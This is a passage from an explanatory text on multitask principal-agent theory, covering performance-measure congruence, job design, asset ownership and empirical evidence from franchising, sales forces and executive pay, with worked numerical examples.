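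Holmstrom and Milgrom say that "risk aversion is not essential for the analysis to follow". The term ½rα²σ² represents a cost of basing pay on an imperfect measure, and they note that a model with a risk-neutral agent could produce the same cost. In George Baker's model, the cost arises because the measure rewards the wrong mix of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulation as another possible source in a footnote.

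The manipulation case takes only a few lines. Suppose that there is no noise, but the agent can inflate its measured performance by an amount m at a cost of m²/(2s), where a larger s means that inflating is easier. Each unit of m earns it α, so it chooses m = sα and wastes ½sα² on doing so. The extra pay that it collects is only a transfer, which the principal recovers by lowering β. The joint surplus is then

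B(t) − C(t) − ½sα²,

which is the same expression as before with s in place of rσ². With s = 1 the example has the same best rate on task 1, 0.29, for an agent that is indifferent to risk. What lowers the rate in this version is how easily the agent can inflate the measure, so a principal should put little weight on a figure that is precise but cheap to fake.

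## Measures that reward the wrong mix of effort

In the formulas so far, each signal depended on a single task, so the principal could set a separate rate for every task it could measure. But many of the figures firms collect depend on several kinds of effort at once. In the furniture shop, an hour spent closing sales raises the month's takings a lot, while an hour spent mending an old customer's broken drawer hardly raises them, even if both hours are worth the same to the owner in the long run. A commission on takings rewards the two kinds of work in that same unequal proportion, whatever its rate.

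Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for measures that reward the wrong mix of effort. There can be far fewer signals than tasks, and a signal can respond to activities the principal doesn't want, such as manipulating the accounts. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) and Feltham and Xie's *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994) focus on this problem. The relevant property is congruence, or how closely the mix of efforts a measure rewards matches the mix the principal values.

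### Direction and noise

Let f be the list of what a unit of each effort is worth to the principal, and g the list of how much a unit of each effort raises the measure. Value is then f·t, the sum of each effort times its worth, and the measure is

p = g·t + ε,

where ε has variance σ². The agent's cost is ½|t|², half the sum of the squared efforts. Effort on one task therefore doesn't make another task harder, and an agent on a fixed wage does nothing.

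With pay αp + β, a unit of effort on task i earns the agent αgᵢ and has a marginal cost of tᵢ, so the agent chooses t = αg. The rate α determines how much work the agent does, but g alone determines the mix. The joint surplus is

αf·g − ½α²(|g|² + rσ²),

and the rate that maximises it is

α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

At this rate the surplus is ½(f·g)²/(|g|² + rσ²). If the principal could observe effort and pay for it directly, the agent would choose t = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². Since f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, the best contract achieves this share of the ideal surplus:

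cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²).

The first factor is the measure's congruence, and the second reflects its noise. Feltham and Xie published the surplus formula. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by these two properties and applied the trade-off between them to research laboratories and nonprofit organisations. He used cos θ as his index of congruence. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it, so that the product of the two factors equals the share of the surplus achieved.

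Suppose selling and after-sales care are each worth 1 per unit, so f = (1, 1) and the ideal surplus is 1. The takings respond only to selling, so their g = (1, 0). The owner could instead base pay on customers' spending over the next five years, which responds equally to both tasks but also to many other things.

| Measure g | rσ² | Rate α | Efforts | cos²θ | Noise factor | Share of ideal surplus |
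|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 67% |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% |

Better bookkeeping can raise the share achieved with takings from 25% to at most 50%. Five-year spending does better than the noisy takings even with four times the error variance, and better than perfectly measured takings if its rσ² is below 2.

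The congruence factor doesn't depend on r. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) classes "get what you pay for" models of this kind among those that leave out risk aversion. Even for a risk-neutral agent, poor congruence lowers the best rate, which is (|f|/|g|)cos θ.

The agent who can inflate its figures by m at a cost of m²/(2s) also fits this framework. If we count inflation in units that cost the agent as much as units of real work, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, √s). The best rate is then 1/(1 + s + rσ²), where the ease of faking, s, and the noise term, rσ², add in the denominator.

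### Right on average

In Baker's 1992 model, the mix is of effort across situations rather than across tasks. The agent learns something about its situation before it acts, and the measure rewards effort more in some situations than in others. Holmstrom and Milgrom, who knew the work before its publication, noted that choosing an effort for each possible situation is mathematically the same as choosing efforts on several tasks, with each situation weighted by its probability.

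In a simple example, the shop has two equally likely kinds of day, and only the salesperson can tell them apart. On one kind, a unit of effort raises takings by 1.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. On the other, it raises takings by 0.5 and is worth 1.5. Takings appear unbiased because a unit of effort adds 1 to both takings and value on average, but a salesperson on commission works three times as hard on the days when her effort is worth least. Even if she is risk neutral and takings contain no other noise, the best commission rate is 0.6, and it achieves only 36% of the ideal surplus.

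Here the agent can see which way the measure errs before deciding how hard to work, so the errors distort its effort even if it is risk-neutral. Noise alone didn't distort a risk-neutral agent's effort, because the agent couldn't predict the errors. A principal who checks only that a measure is right on average will miss this distortion.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The angle between f and g depends on the units of effort, and it gives the right answer only in units that make every task equally costly to the agent. Much of the literature assumes such units. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compared measures with the same signal–noise ratio |g|²/σ² and proved that a perfectly congruent measure is sure to beat the others only if all tasks are equally difficult and effort on one doesn't affect the cost of another.

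To see why, let task i cost ½cᵢtᵢ² and write ρ for the signal–noise ratio. Schnedler's surplus formula then implies that the best measure weights each task in proportion to

fᵢ / (1 + rcᵢ/ρ).

If two tasks are equally valuable, the second is three times as costly and r/ρ = 1, the best measure gives the second task half the weight of the first. The same amount of risk placed on the agent induces more effort on tasks where effort costs less, so a risk-averse agent should face a measure tilted towards its easier tasks. If the agent is not risk-averse, the weights reduce to fᵢ and the congruent measure is again best.

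Interactions between tasks can also make an incongruent measure the better choice. In Budde's example, only task 1 has value, and the cost is t₁² − t₁t₂ + t₂², so work on either task makes the other easier. The measure (1, 0), with variance 1, is perfectly congruent. The measure (1, 1), with variance 2, is not, but it has the same signal–noise ratio. This second measure has a squared cosine of 0.5, yet without noise it would achieve 75% of the ideal surplus, because even the ideal contract has the agent do some of task 2. It is the better measure when r is above 2. Budde shows that the cosine formula still works if the tasks are redefined so that cost is again a sum of squares, but the new "tasks" are awkward to interpret, since one of them is doing more of task 2 and less of task 1.

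To judge a measure's congruence fully, a principal therefore has to compare it with her own goals and know something about what the agent finds hard.

### When a second measure helps

With two measures the agent's effort is α₁g₁ + α₂g₂, so the principal can influence the mix by changing the ratio of the rates. If neither measure contains noise, she can reach the ideal whenever some combination of g₁ and g₂ equals f. For any number of measures, the best rates are

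α = (GᵀG + rΣ)⁻¹Gᵀf,

where the columns of the matrix G are the lists g₁, g₂ and so on.

Starting from takings with rσ² = 1, which achieve 25% of the ideal surplus, the owner might add any of the following, each with an independent error:

| Second measure | rσ² of the second measure | Share with both | Share if neither had noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another count of sales, (1, 0) | 1 | 33% | 50% |
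| A survey on after-sales care, (0, 1) | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| The same survey, less reliable | 4 | 35% | 100% |
| Five-year spending, (1, 1) | 4 | 45% | 100% |

A second count of sales reduces the noise but doesn't change the mix of effort being rewarded. The unreliable survey has four times the error variance of the second count, but it adds slightly more because it gives the salesperson a reason to do work that takings don't reward.

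The second measure can help even if it doesn't track anything the principal wants. Suppose that f = (1, 0) and the only measure is (1, 1), where the second activity is padding the figures. Used alone and without noise, this measure achieves 50% of the ideal. Adding an audit that detects only padding, (0, 1), lets the principal pay for the first measure and deduct for padding the audit detects. If the audit is exact, rates of 1 and −1 eliminate padding and reach the ideal. If the audit is noisy, with rσ² = 1, the best rates are 0.67 and −0.33, and the contract achieves 67% of the ideal.

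Adding a measure can't make the best contract worse, apart from the cost of collecting it, since the principal can set its rate to zero. But two measures can produce only those mixes of effort that combine g₁ and g₂, and in a job with ten tasks these usually won't include f.

The principal can also choose a different agent. Chaigneau (2026) finds that firms that select their managers as well as paying them do best to hire people whose own preferences lean towards the poorly measured dimension of the job. The firm can then offer strong incentives for what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to sustain effort on the rest. This could explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals tie little of the chief executive's pay to those goals but hire executives who care about them. In the shop, a salesperson who enjoys looking after customers is less likely to neglect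 them when the commission is high.

### Estimating what each task is worth

The formulas take f as known, but an owner may not know how much after-sales care contributes to profit. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2026) proposes a way to estimate f from a record of past contracts, signals and benefits. The method requires the principal to eventually observe the benefit of each period's work, possibly with noise, even though pay doesn't depend on it.

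Regressing benefits on the signals does not reliably estimate what each task is worth, because the signals contain errors. If the survey error has the same variance as after-sales effort, and the two kinds of effort vary independently, the regression will put the worth of after-sales care at about half its true value. Noise would then count twice against the badly measured task, once in the estimate of its worth and again in the risk premium.

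Zuo uses the contract as an instrumental variable, something that shifts effort but is unrelated to the errors in measuring it. With one task, suppose the owner randomly chooses some months for a low pay rate and others for a high one. The errors average out within each group of months, so if the average signal rises from 2 to 4 and the average benefit from 6 to 12, a unit of effort is worth 6/2 = 3. With several tasks, Zuo estimates f by requiring the part of the benefit left unexplained by f·x to be uncorrelated with every pay rate. The rates must have varied in as many independent directions as there are tasks, because an owner who always raised two rates together couldn't separate their effects.

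To get from f to a contract, Zuo makes further assumptions. Agents are risk neutral and receive no fixed sum, and their cost functions are homogeneous of a known degree q, so that doubling all efforts multiplies cost by 2^q. Under these conditions the agent's expected pay, α·t, equals qC(t). The principal keeps f·t − qC(t), which is largest when the marginal cost of each task is fᵢ/q. Since the agent equates marginal cost with the rate, the best contract is

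α = f/q.

For quadratic costs, the best pay rate for each task is half of that task's value. The same contract is best for all agents who share q, even if their abilities differ greatly. The rates are below full value only because the principal can't charge the agent a fee for the job. Risk aversion would change how the rates are set but not the estimate of f, which requires only that each signal equal effort on average.

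Experimenting with pay lowers the principal's payoff, since she has to use contracts that she expects to be wrong. Zuo's procedure for d tasks and T rounds sets random rates for the first d√T rounds and then uses the estimated best contract. With five tasks and 10,000 rounds, the experiment takes 500 rounds. The total loss compared with the best contract grows roughly as √T, and Zuo shows that no procedure can guarantee slower growth.

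The principal can avoid deliberate experiments if she has two independent measurements of every task, such as two exams on the same material or ratings from several customers. One measurement serves as the instrument for the other. This works if agents' talents differ enough that their efforts on the tasks vary separately, and the loss then grows only logarithmically with T. Zuo tested both estimators only in simulations, not on data from real workplaces. In those simulations, which had five tasks, the error shrank roughly as 1/√T. In the model, each agent responds only to the current contract, but an employee who expects this year's results to determine next year's rates might behave differently.

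The most restrictive assumption is that every task has its own unbiased signal. If one task has none, changes in pay alter benefits through effort that the principal can't see. In the earlier example, each extra unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of equally valuable unmeasured teaching, so a principal who compared schools with high and low bonuses would value test preparation at 0.5 instead of 1. That figure is wrong as an estimate of f, but it is the best bonus rate for a risk-neutral teacher when the contract includes a fixed sum. The same holds for a single measure that mixes several efforts. A small rise in α changes value in proportion to f·g and the measure in proportion to |g|², and the ratio f·g/|g|² is the best rate for a risk-neutral agent. The principal can therefore find the right rate for a flawed measure by experiment, without knowing f or g, but can't learn from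 the experiment how much surplus a more congruent measure would add.

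## Grouping tasks, restricting activities and owning assets

A school that can't measure the teaching of reasoning can cut its bonus for test scores, but it could also have different teachers teach reasoning and the tested material. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse three ways besides pay that a principal can influence an agent. The principal can decide who owns the equipment, what else the agent may do in working hours, and which tasks belong in the same job. All three change what the agent gives up by spending an hour on a particular task.

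### Employees and contractors

Suppose the furniture shop needs a driver with a van. The driver's attention to deliveries, t₁, brings in receipts of B(t₁) on average, which the shop can measure with some error. Attention to the van, t₂, adds V(t₂) to its value on average. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay can't depend on this value, because assets are so hard to value that accountants usually depreciate the original price on a fixed schedule. Whoever owns the van still gains or loses when its value changes. As with the home contractor, the driver's cost depends only on total attention, and the driver would willingly work some amount t̄ for a fixed wage.

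If the shop owns the van, the driver is an employee. The shop then faces the same problem as the homeowner, because any payment for deliveries leads the driver to neglect the van. So a fixed wage is the best contract for an employee if t̄ spent on both activities is worth more than any amount of work on only one.

If the driver owns the van, a fixed wage leads the driver to neglect the deliveries instead, because only time spent maintaining the van makes the driver richer. To correct this, the shop has to pay for deliveries. If it pays their full value, α = 1, the driver receives everything that both activities produce and chooses the ideal efforts. But the driver also bears all the risk, with a premium of ½r(α²σₓ² + σᵥ²), where σₓ² is the error variance of the receipts and σᵥ² is that of the van's value. Lowering α reduces only the part of the premium that comes from the receipts.

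In the following example, B and V are both 2√t, the cost is ½(t₁ + t₂)² − (t₁ + t₂), and rσ² is the same for the receipts and the van.

| rσ² | Contractor's best rate | Surplus with a contractor | Surplus with an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 3.56 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.19 | 3.33 |

The employee bears no risk, so the last column doesn't change. The surplus with a contractor falls as rσ² rises, and the shop should own the van once rσ² exceeds about 0.8. Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper gives the general result that contracting is best when the agent is not very risk-averse and both variances are low. An increase in risk aversion or either variance can only move the choice towards employment.

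Risk aversion is essential here, unlike in the home contractor example, where the contractor couldn't take over the kitchen. With r = 0, the driver should always own the van. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the objection that an independent sales agent may be a large firm, for which risk aversion hardly matters. They reply that a model with risk-neutral parties can produce a similar cost if the principal also contributes something hard to observe. In that model, when the two contributions are equally important and costly, the party whose contribution is harder to measure should receive the residual return.

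The economist Oliver Williamson had observed that incentives are weaker inside firms than in markets. The leading theories of ownership at the time emphasised investments that are worth most within one relationship. In the 1991 model, neither party makes such an investment, and the difference in incentives comes from the difficulty of measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this difficulty may explain why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They cite data on sales forces and fast-food franchises in support. With a general quadratic cost function, the employee's rate can be positive, but it is always below the contractor's.

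### Private business in working hours

A principal can also get more work on a task by forbidding the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can ban a private activity but can't limit the time the agent spends on it. An office, for instance, can enforce a ban on personal phone calls much more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of the working day.

Suppose an hour of the salesperson's work is worth p to the shop and earns her α. She also has private business, which is worth v(t) to her if she spends t hours on it, and each further hour adds less than the one before. She continues with it until another hour would add only α, which she could earn in the shop instead. Her total hours, including private business, depend only on α, because she stops when the effort of another hour of either kind would outweigh α. Each hour of private business therefore takes an hour away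 from the shop.

If the owner allows the activity and the agent spends t hours on it, the agent gains v(t) and the shop loses work worth pt. The two can share any net gain through the fixed wage, so the owner should allow the activity if v(t)/t, the average value of the agent's hours on it, is above p. But the agent stops when another hour on the activity is worth less to her than the commission she could earn by working. A higher commission therefore makes her stop sooner, while her hours on the activity are still valuable, which raises the average. An agent with stronger incentives should therefore have more freedom (Proposition 3).

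Suppose v(t) = a·t^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. The last hour is worth γ·a·t^(γ−1) and the average hour a·t^(γ−1), so the last hour is always worth γ times the average. She stops when the last hour is worth α, at which point the average is α/γ. The owner should allow the activity exactly when α/γ is at least p, that is, when

α ≥ γp.

The scale of the activity, a, no longer appears. It affects how long she spends on the activity but not whether the owner should allow it.

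The table compares two activities when p = 1. Private phone calls have a = 1.2 and γ = 0.5, and restoring chairs for her own customers has a = 1.6 and γ = 0.75.

| α | Activity | Hours a month | Worth to her | Shop work lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Phone calls | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | Restoring chairs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 | −3.2 |
| 0.8 | Phone calls | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
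| 0.8 | Restoring chairs | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

At a commission of 0.6, the owner should allow the phone calls and forbid the restoring, even though restoring is worth more than phone calls over any period longer than about 20 minutes. If the owner could limit the agent to two hours of restoring a month, the net gain would be 0.69, nearly twice the most that phone calls could add. Without that limit, she would spend 16 hours on it because its returns fall so slowly, and the result would be a net loss. Making restoring more valuable by raising a by a tenth would increase both her hours and the net loss by almost half.

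Proposition 4 turns to the choice of α. The best rate is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/R),

where R is the number of extra hours she gives the shop per unit increase in α. In the one-task model, R was 1/C″. Private business makes R larger because she can now take hours from it as well as work longer, and a larger R calls for a higher commission. Greater freedom thus makes strong incentives more worthwhile, and strong incentives make greater freedom safer.

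If the shop can measure her work perfectly, α = p and it bans no activities. As measurement gets worse, α falls and the shop bans more activities, eventually including some it would permit if it could observe her effort. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. They also expect people who work from home to depend more on performance pay.

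In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), Holmstrom and Milgrom combined these results. They argued that strong performance pay, ownership of assets by the worker and freedom from direct controls complement one another, so they should tend to occur together. A contractor typically has all three, while an employee has weak incentives, uses the firm's equipment and follows its rules. Changing only one may therefore do harm. If an employer introduces a commission but still owns the van, the worker will probably neglect the van.

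### One person for each task

To study job design, Holmström and Milgrom consider two identical agents and a large number of small tasks. Each task needs a fixed amount of attention, which either agent or both can supply, and has its own performance measure with an independent error. An agent's cost depends only on its total hours so, as before, it must earn the same hourly rate on each of its tasks, and that rate must equal its marginal cost.

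Two agents should never share responsibility for a task (Proposition 5). An agent needs the full rate to do even a small part of a task, so if two agents share it, both bear the full noise in its measure. Suppose two tasks each have rσ² = 1 and both agents earn a rate of 1 on each task they do. If they share both tasks, each agent bears a risk premium of 0.5 on each task, which makes four premiums in total. If each takes one task alone, their hours and rates stay the same but only two premiums remain.

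The principal must also decide how to group tasks. Suppose for now that agent 1 works fewer hours than agent 2. Its marginal cost is then lower, so it needs a lower rate, α₁ < α₂. A task with error variance σ² carries a risk premium of ½rα₁²σ² if agent 1 does it and ½rα₂²σ² if agent 2 does. If agent 2 has a noisy task and agent 1 has a precisely measured one of the same length, swapping them reduces the total premium without changing anyone's hours. The principal should therefore give agent 1 the noisiest tasks and agent 2 the most precisely measured ones (Proposition 6). When tasks differ in length, the principal should rank them by variance per hour, because a long task yields more work for the same premium.

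Proposition 7 shows that the agents should work different hours, even though they are identical. If they worked equal hours, they would earn equal rates and it wouldn't matter which agent did which tasks, so we can assume agent 1 has the noisy ones. Moving a little work from agent 1 to agent 2 would hardly change the total cost of effort, because the marginal cost of an hour is the same for both. But agent 1's rate would fall, which would lower the premium on all the noisy tasks. Agent 2's rate would rise by the same amount, but this would add less to the premium because agent 2's tasks have little noise. The total premium would therefore fall, so equal hours can't have been the best arrangement.

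Suppose some tasks are measured exactly and need one unit of attention in total. The other tasks also need one unit in total, and their variances sum to σ², with rσ² = 1. Each agent's cost is half the square of its hours, so its rate equals its hours.

| Arrangement | Hours | Cost of effort | Risk premiums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents share every task | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
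| One agent per task, equal hours | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| One agent per task, best split | 0.86 and 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.43 |

In the best split, agent 2 does all the precise tasks and a seventh of the noisy ones. Most of the saving comes from ending joint responsibility, and the unequal split adds much less.

These examples hold the work on each task fixed, but separation also helps when the principal chooses how much work to ask for. Earlier, an agent with one exactly measured task and one with rσ² = 4 had to be paid at a rate of 0.2 on both. If a different person does each task, the rate on the exactly measured task can rise to 1 while the other stays at 0.2. A school could likewise pay a teacher of basic skills by results and a teacher of reasoning a fixed wage, since neither would have a competing task to neglect.

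### Caveats about the model

Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". In the model, the principal can group tasks freely, but in real jobs many tasks are inseparable. A worker paid by the piece can always work faster and less carefully, so the employer can't make one person responsible for quantity and another for quality. The model also requires tasks to be small. With a few tasks of equal length, the agents may end up with the same hours, and then all groupings are equally good. With large tasks of different lengths, evening out the workloads may matter more than grouping tasks by how well the principal can measure them.

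The grouping also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the same disturbance affects two tasks, as with the badly set exam, giving them to different agents lets the principal compare the agents' results and discount the common error. Even without comparisons, separating the tasks reduces risk because no agent is exposed to the disturbance twice. If the errors tend to cancel, the same agent should do both tasks, whether or not the tasks are equally easy to measure. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier, and it assumes that people never change jobs.

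### Later results on grouping

Giving each person one task works less well when only joint output is measured. Itoh (1993), in *Job Design, Delegation, and Cooperation*, studied two tasks whose combined output is the only basis for pay. Two specialists would each bear all the noise in that output, whereas one agent doing both tasks would bear it once. But the tasks are cost substitutes, so an agent who does both finds each more tiring. Itoh proved that one agent should do both if the tasks interfere only slightly. In his model, with cost ½a₁² + ½a₂² + b·a₁a₂ for efforts a₁ and a₂ and with rσ² = 1, one agent is better when b is below about 0.24. If the principal could observe effort, two specialists would be better for any b above zero.

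Measuring output jointly also weakens the case for making one agent solely responsible for each task. If two specialists already earn a share of joint output, each has a reason to help with the other's task, and the principal doesn't have to expose either to a new source of risk. Itoh found that sharing tasks then raises the surplus unless the tasks are perfect substitutes.

A firm may have several performance measures that each combine more than one task. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, described two salespeople who share four tasks: selling and customer care for each of two customers. The firm records only total sales to each customer. Suppose that selling and care are equally valuable but one raises recorded sales twice as much as the other, and that the sales figure is exact for one customer and too noisy to use for the other. Under the 1991 rule, one salesperson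 would do both of the well-measured tasks. The sales figure would then distort how she divides her effort between them, and the two tasks would yield at most 90% of their ideal surplus. If each salesperson takes one of these tasks instead, the firm can set a separate rate for each and achieve 100%.

Corts traces the disagreement to two assumptions. Holmström and Milgrom give every task its own measure, so an agent with only well-measured tasks faces no distortion. They wrote that redefining the tasks suitably makes this assumption harmless, but Corts points out that this requires an invertible relation between tasks and measures, and so as many measures as tasks. They also assume that the agent likes work, whereas Corts's agents do nothing without incentive pay, so a job made up only of unmeasurable tasks produces nothing. Risk still favours individual accountability in his model, because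 team members' pay depends on two noisy measures instead of one. He finds that teams are better when the distortion is severe, and that individual accountability is better when the agents are risk-averse enough.

Replacing risk aversion with limited liability can also reverse the rule. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, reports a 2001 result by Laux that combining tasks then reduces the net gain the principal has to leave the agent. Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and working costs the agent 1. A risk-neutral agent with one task needs a bonus of 2.5 for success, which pays 2 on average and leaves a net gain of 1, so two such agents gain 2 in total. If one agent does both tasks at a total cost of 2 and earns a bonus only when both succeed, it needs a bonus of about 4.17, and its net gain is 0.67.

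In all of these models, the principal sets the contract once. Meyer, Olsen and Torsvik (1995), in *Limited Intertemporal Commitment and Job Design*, considered a principal who can't commit to long-term pay. An employee who does well this year may then face a tougher standard next year, so they have a reason to hold back. The paper found that it can be best to make workers jointly responsible for tasks and give them similar jobs, each combining some tasks that are easy to measure with others that are hard to measure. An earlier paper of the same title, by Olsen and Torsvik (1994), showed that the commitment problem gets worse if the principal follows the advice from single-contract models, including giving more freedom for outside activities to workers whose performance is measured well.

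Whether to separate tasks may also depend on how much the parties value their future dealings. Ishihara (2016), in *On Multitasking and Job Design in Relational Contracts*, analysed agreements that hold only because both sides want the relationship to continue. When the performance measure combines and distorts the tasks, assigning them to several agents improves the mix of effort but makes the agreement harder to sustain. In his model, separation is best only if the parties value the future enough.

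## Evidence from human workplaces

The multitask model predicts how agents divide their effort and how principals set pay, ownership and job descriptions in response. Contract records show what principals chose, but rarely how agents spent their time. Studies of pay changes show how agents responded, but because a government or a researcher usually made the change, they reveal little about how principals set pay on their own.

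### Contracts that firms chose

An electronics manufacturer can sell through its own employees or through independent representatives on commission. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied this choice in 1984 and found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople where some aspects of the job were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite the study as evidence for the theory of ownership.

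Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper gives two reasons why firms might employ salespeople directly when their performance is hard to measure. The first is the ownership model, in which poor measurement favours employment. The second is that an employer may find it easier to stop a salesperson from selling competitors' products, which matters most when the commission is too weak to keep her attention on the firm's own. Data on who employs whom fit both reasons equally well.

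The same study does not support the prediction about risk. In the model, hard-to-measure work and volatile results both mean a large σ², so both should favour employment. The electronics firms did favour employment when work was hard to measure, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) lists the study among those that found no significant link between risk and the choice of sales force.

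Fast-food chains allow a closer comparison because they own some restaurants and franchise others that sell the same food under the same name. A franchisee keeps most of what the outlet earns. Holmstrom and Milgrom, citing work by Alan Krueger and by James Brickley and Frederick Dark, say that managers of identical company-owned outlets receive no incentive pay. Prendergast says only that their incentives are weaker. Both accounts fit the ownership model's prediction that the same work carries stronger incentives outside the firm than inside it.

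But chains don't choose at random which outlets to franchise. In all eight studies that Prendergast tabulates on this point, franchising was more common where an outlet would be costly to supervise directly, for instance because it was far from headquarters, in a rural area or without a sister outlet nearby. A one-task model can explain this, because an owner who can't watch the manager would sell the manager the right to the outlet's profits even if there were no second task to neglect.

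Petrol stations provide some evidence that strong incentives and freedom go together. Shepard (1992), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price and Asset Characteristics*, used data on individual stations in eastern Massachusetts. Oil companies chose contracts with strong incentives and little direct control for stations whose features made the dealer's unobservable effort important. They accepted somewhat weaker incentives in exchange for more control when observable effort mattered relatively more.

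None of these comparisons tests the multitask model's distinctive prediction that pay for one task should depend on the nature of another. *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice* (Slade, 1996) tests this prediction using contracts between oil companies and service stations in Vancouver. Slade's model predicts stronger incentives for selling petrol when the station's other business is not highly complementary with it. Her notion of complementarity covers demand and risk as well as the cost of effort, so this need not contradict the earlier result that an unmeasured complement raises the best rate, which concerned only the cost of effort.

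If drivers who stop for petrol also spend money in the station's other business, a dealer who keeps that business's profits already has a reason to sell petrol, so the oil company can offer a weaker incentive to sell it. Risk is another reason to weaken the incentive. If the two businesses tend to have good and bad months together, the variance of the dealer's income includes an extra 2α₁α₂σ₁₂, where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the errors. With both rates at 0.5 and both values of rσ² at 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the risk premium from 0.25 to 0.375. A one-task model gives no reason for petrol pay to vary with what else the station sells, so comparing stations with different second businesses can distinguish it from the multitask model, which the franchising comparison can't do.

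Lafontaine and Slade (2013) survey the research on franchising and find that the empirical regularities are robust but fit the theory less well, with the clearest disagreement over risk. Where the simple model disagrees with the data, they add neglected features that bring its predictions closer. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but a model adjusted to fit known facts gets little support from them.

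### Does pay fall where risk is higher?

In the formula α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²), the incentive rate α falls as the noise σ² rises. Prendergast collected the studies that had tested this prediction and classified each by whether it found a relationship significant at the 5% level.

| Agents | Studies | Weaker incentives with more risk | Stronger incentives with more risk | No significant relationship |
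|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchisees | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The executive studies mostly compare how much of the firm its managers own with the volatility of its returns. The sharecropping studies look at how much of the harvest tenants keep where profits or yields vary more. The franchising studies test whether chains franchise more of their outlets in riskier settings. Studies of subcontractors, timber sales, gas contracts, sales forces and gold mining show little pattern. Of the 19 studies in the table, three support the theory and nine contradict it, and Prendergast notes that publication bias could make even this count too favorable to the theory.

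#### Delegation

Prendergast's own explanation starts with a construction company that runs projects in Canada, where it knows the business, and in Armenia, where it doesn't. In Canada, headquarters can tell the project manager what to do, check that he does it and pay him a salary. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know what the manager there should be doing, so it leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit. So the manager in the more uncertain place has the stronger incentives.

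In the simplest version of his model, the manager can work on one of two activities. Their returns are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance σ², and output is the return on the chosen activity plus the manager's effort. Only the manager knows the returns. He also gets a small private benefit, B, from one of the activities, and the principal doesn't know which. She can pay for effort, which costs mₑ to monitor, or for output, which costs more to monitor (m_y).

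If she pays for effort, the manager works as hard as she wants, but on the activity he prefers, whose return averages zero. If she pays for output, he chooses the more productive activity. The larger of two such returns averages σ/√π, about 0.56σ. He then works on his favourite only half the time, so the parties lose B/2. Paying for output is therefore better when

σ/√π > m_y − mₑ + B/2.

If m_y − mₑ = 0.4 and B = 0.1, the principal should switch to output pay once σ is above about 0.80. Everyone in this model is risk neutral, so output pay carries no risk premium. With three activities, the best return averages 0.85σ, and the threshold falls to about 0.55. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs should more often carry output pay if the principal has a good overall measure of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests the opposite for jobs that are complex because they include tasks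 nobody can measure.

On this account, the studies leave out how much discretion the agent has. Uncertainty leads firms to delegate, which leads them to pay for output. A manager in a predictable business may face equally strong incentives because his employer watches what he does, but researchers see only the part of his pay that depends on output.

An early study of Indian farming fits this reading. Hanumantha Rao reported in 1971 that tobacco farmers in Andhra Pradesh were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent, which let them keep all of any extra harvest, although tobacco yields were much less certain. Rao attributed this to tobacco farmers having more decisions to make. Land suited to rice was usually unsuitable for other crops, so the area planted with rice hardly changed with its relative price.

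If delegation explains the positive relationship, the relationship should disappear among agents with equal discretion. Prendergast found only one test of this, in Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study of franchising. Chains franchised more where the risk of bankruptcy was higher, but among franchised outlets the link between risk and the royalty rate was negative and not statistically significant (t = 1.4). Prendergast takes this as support for the delegation explanation. It doesn't support the insurance prediction, because a royalty is the chain's share of sales, so a chain that wanted to shield franchisees from risk would charge a higher royalty in riskier settings, and the estimate has the opposite sign.

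Prendergast also shows when his prediction can fail. A surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates might avoid the most dangerous cases. Colleagues would notice if she did this with appendectomies, but not so easily with experimental surgery. If uncertainty makes a measure much easier to game, output pay can lose its advantage in uncertain settings, and the negative relationship may return. He therefore expects a positive relationship mainly where output measures are good, as in farming and franchising. He suggests that boards may constrain chief executives so little that they all have similar discretion, in which case no positive relationship would appear.

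#### Sorting and bad measures of risk

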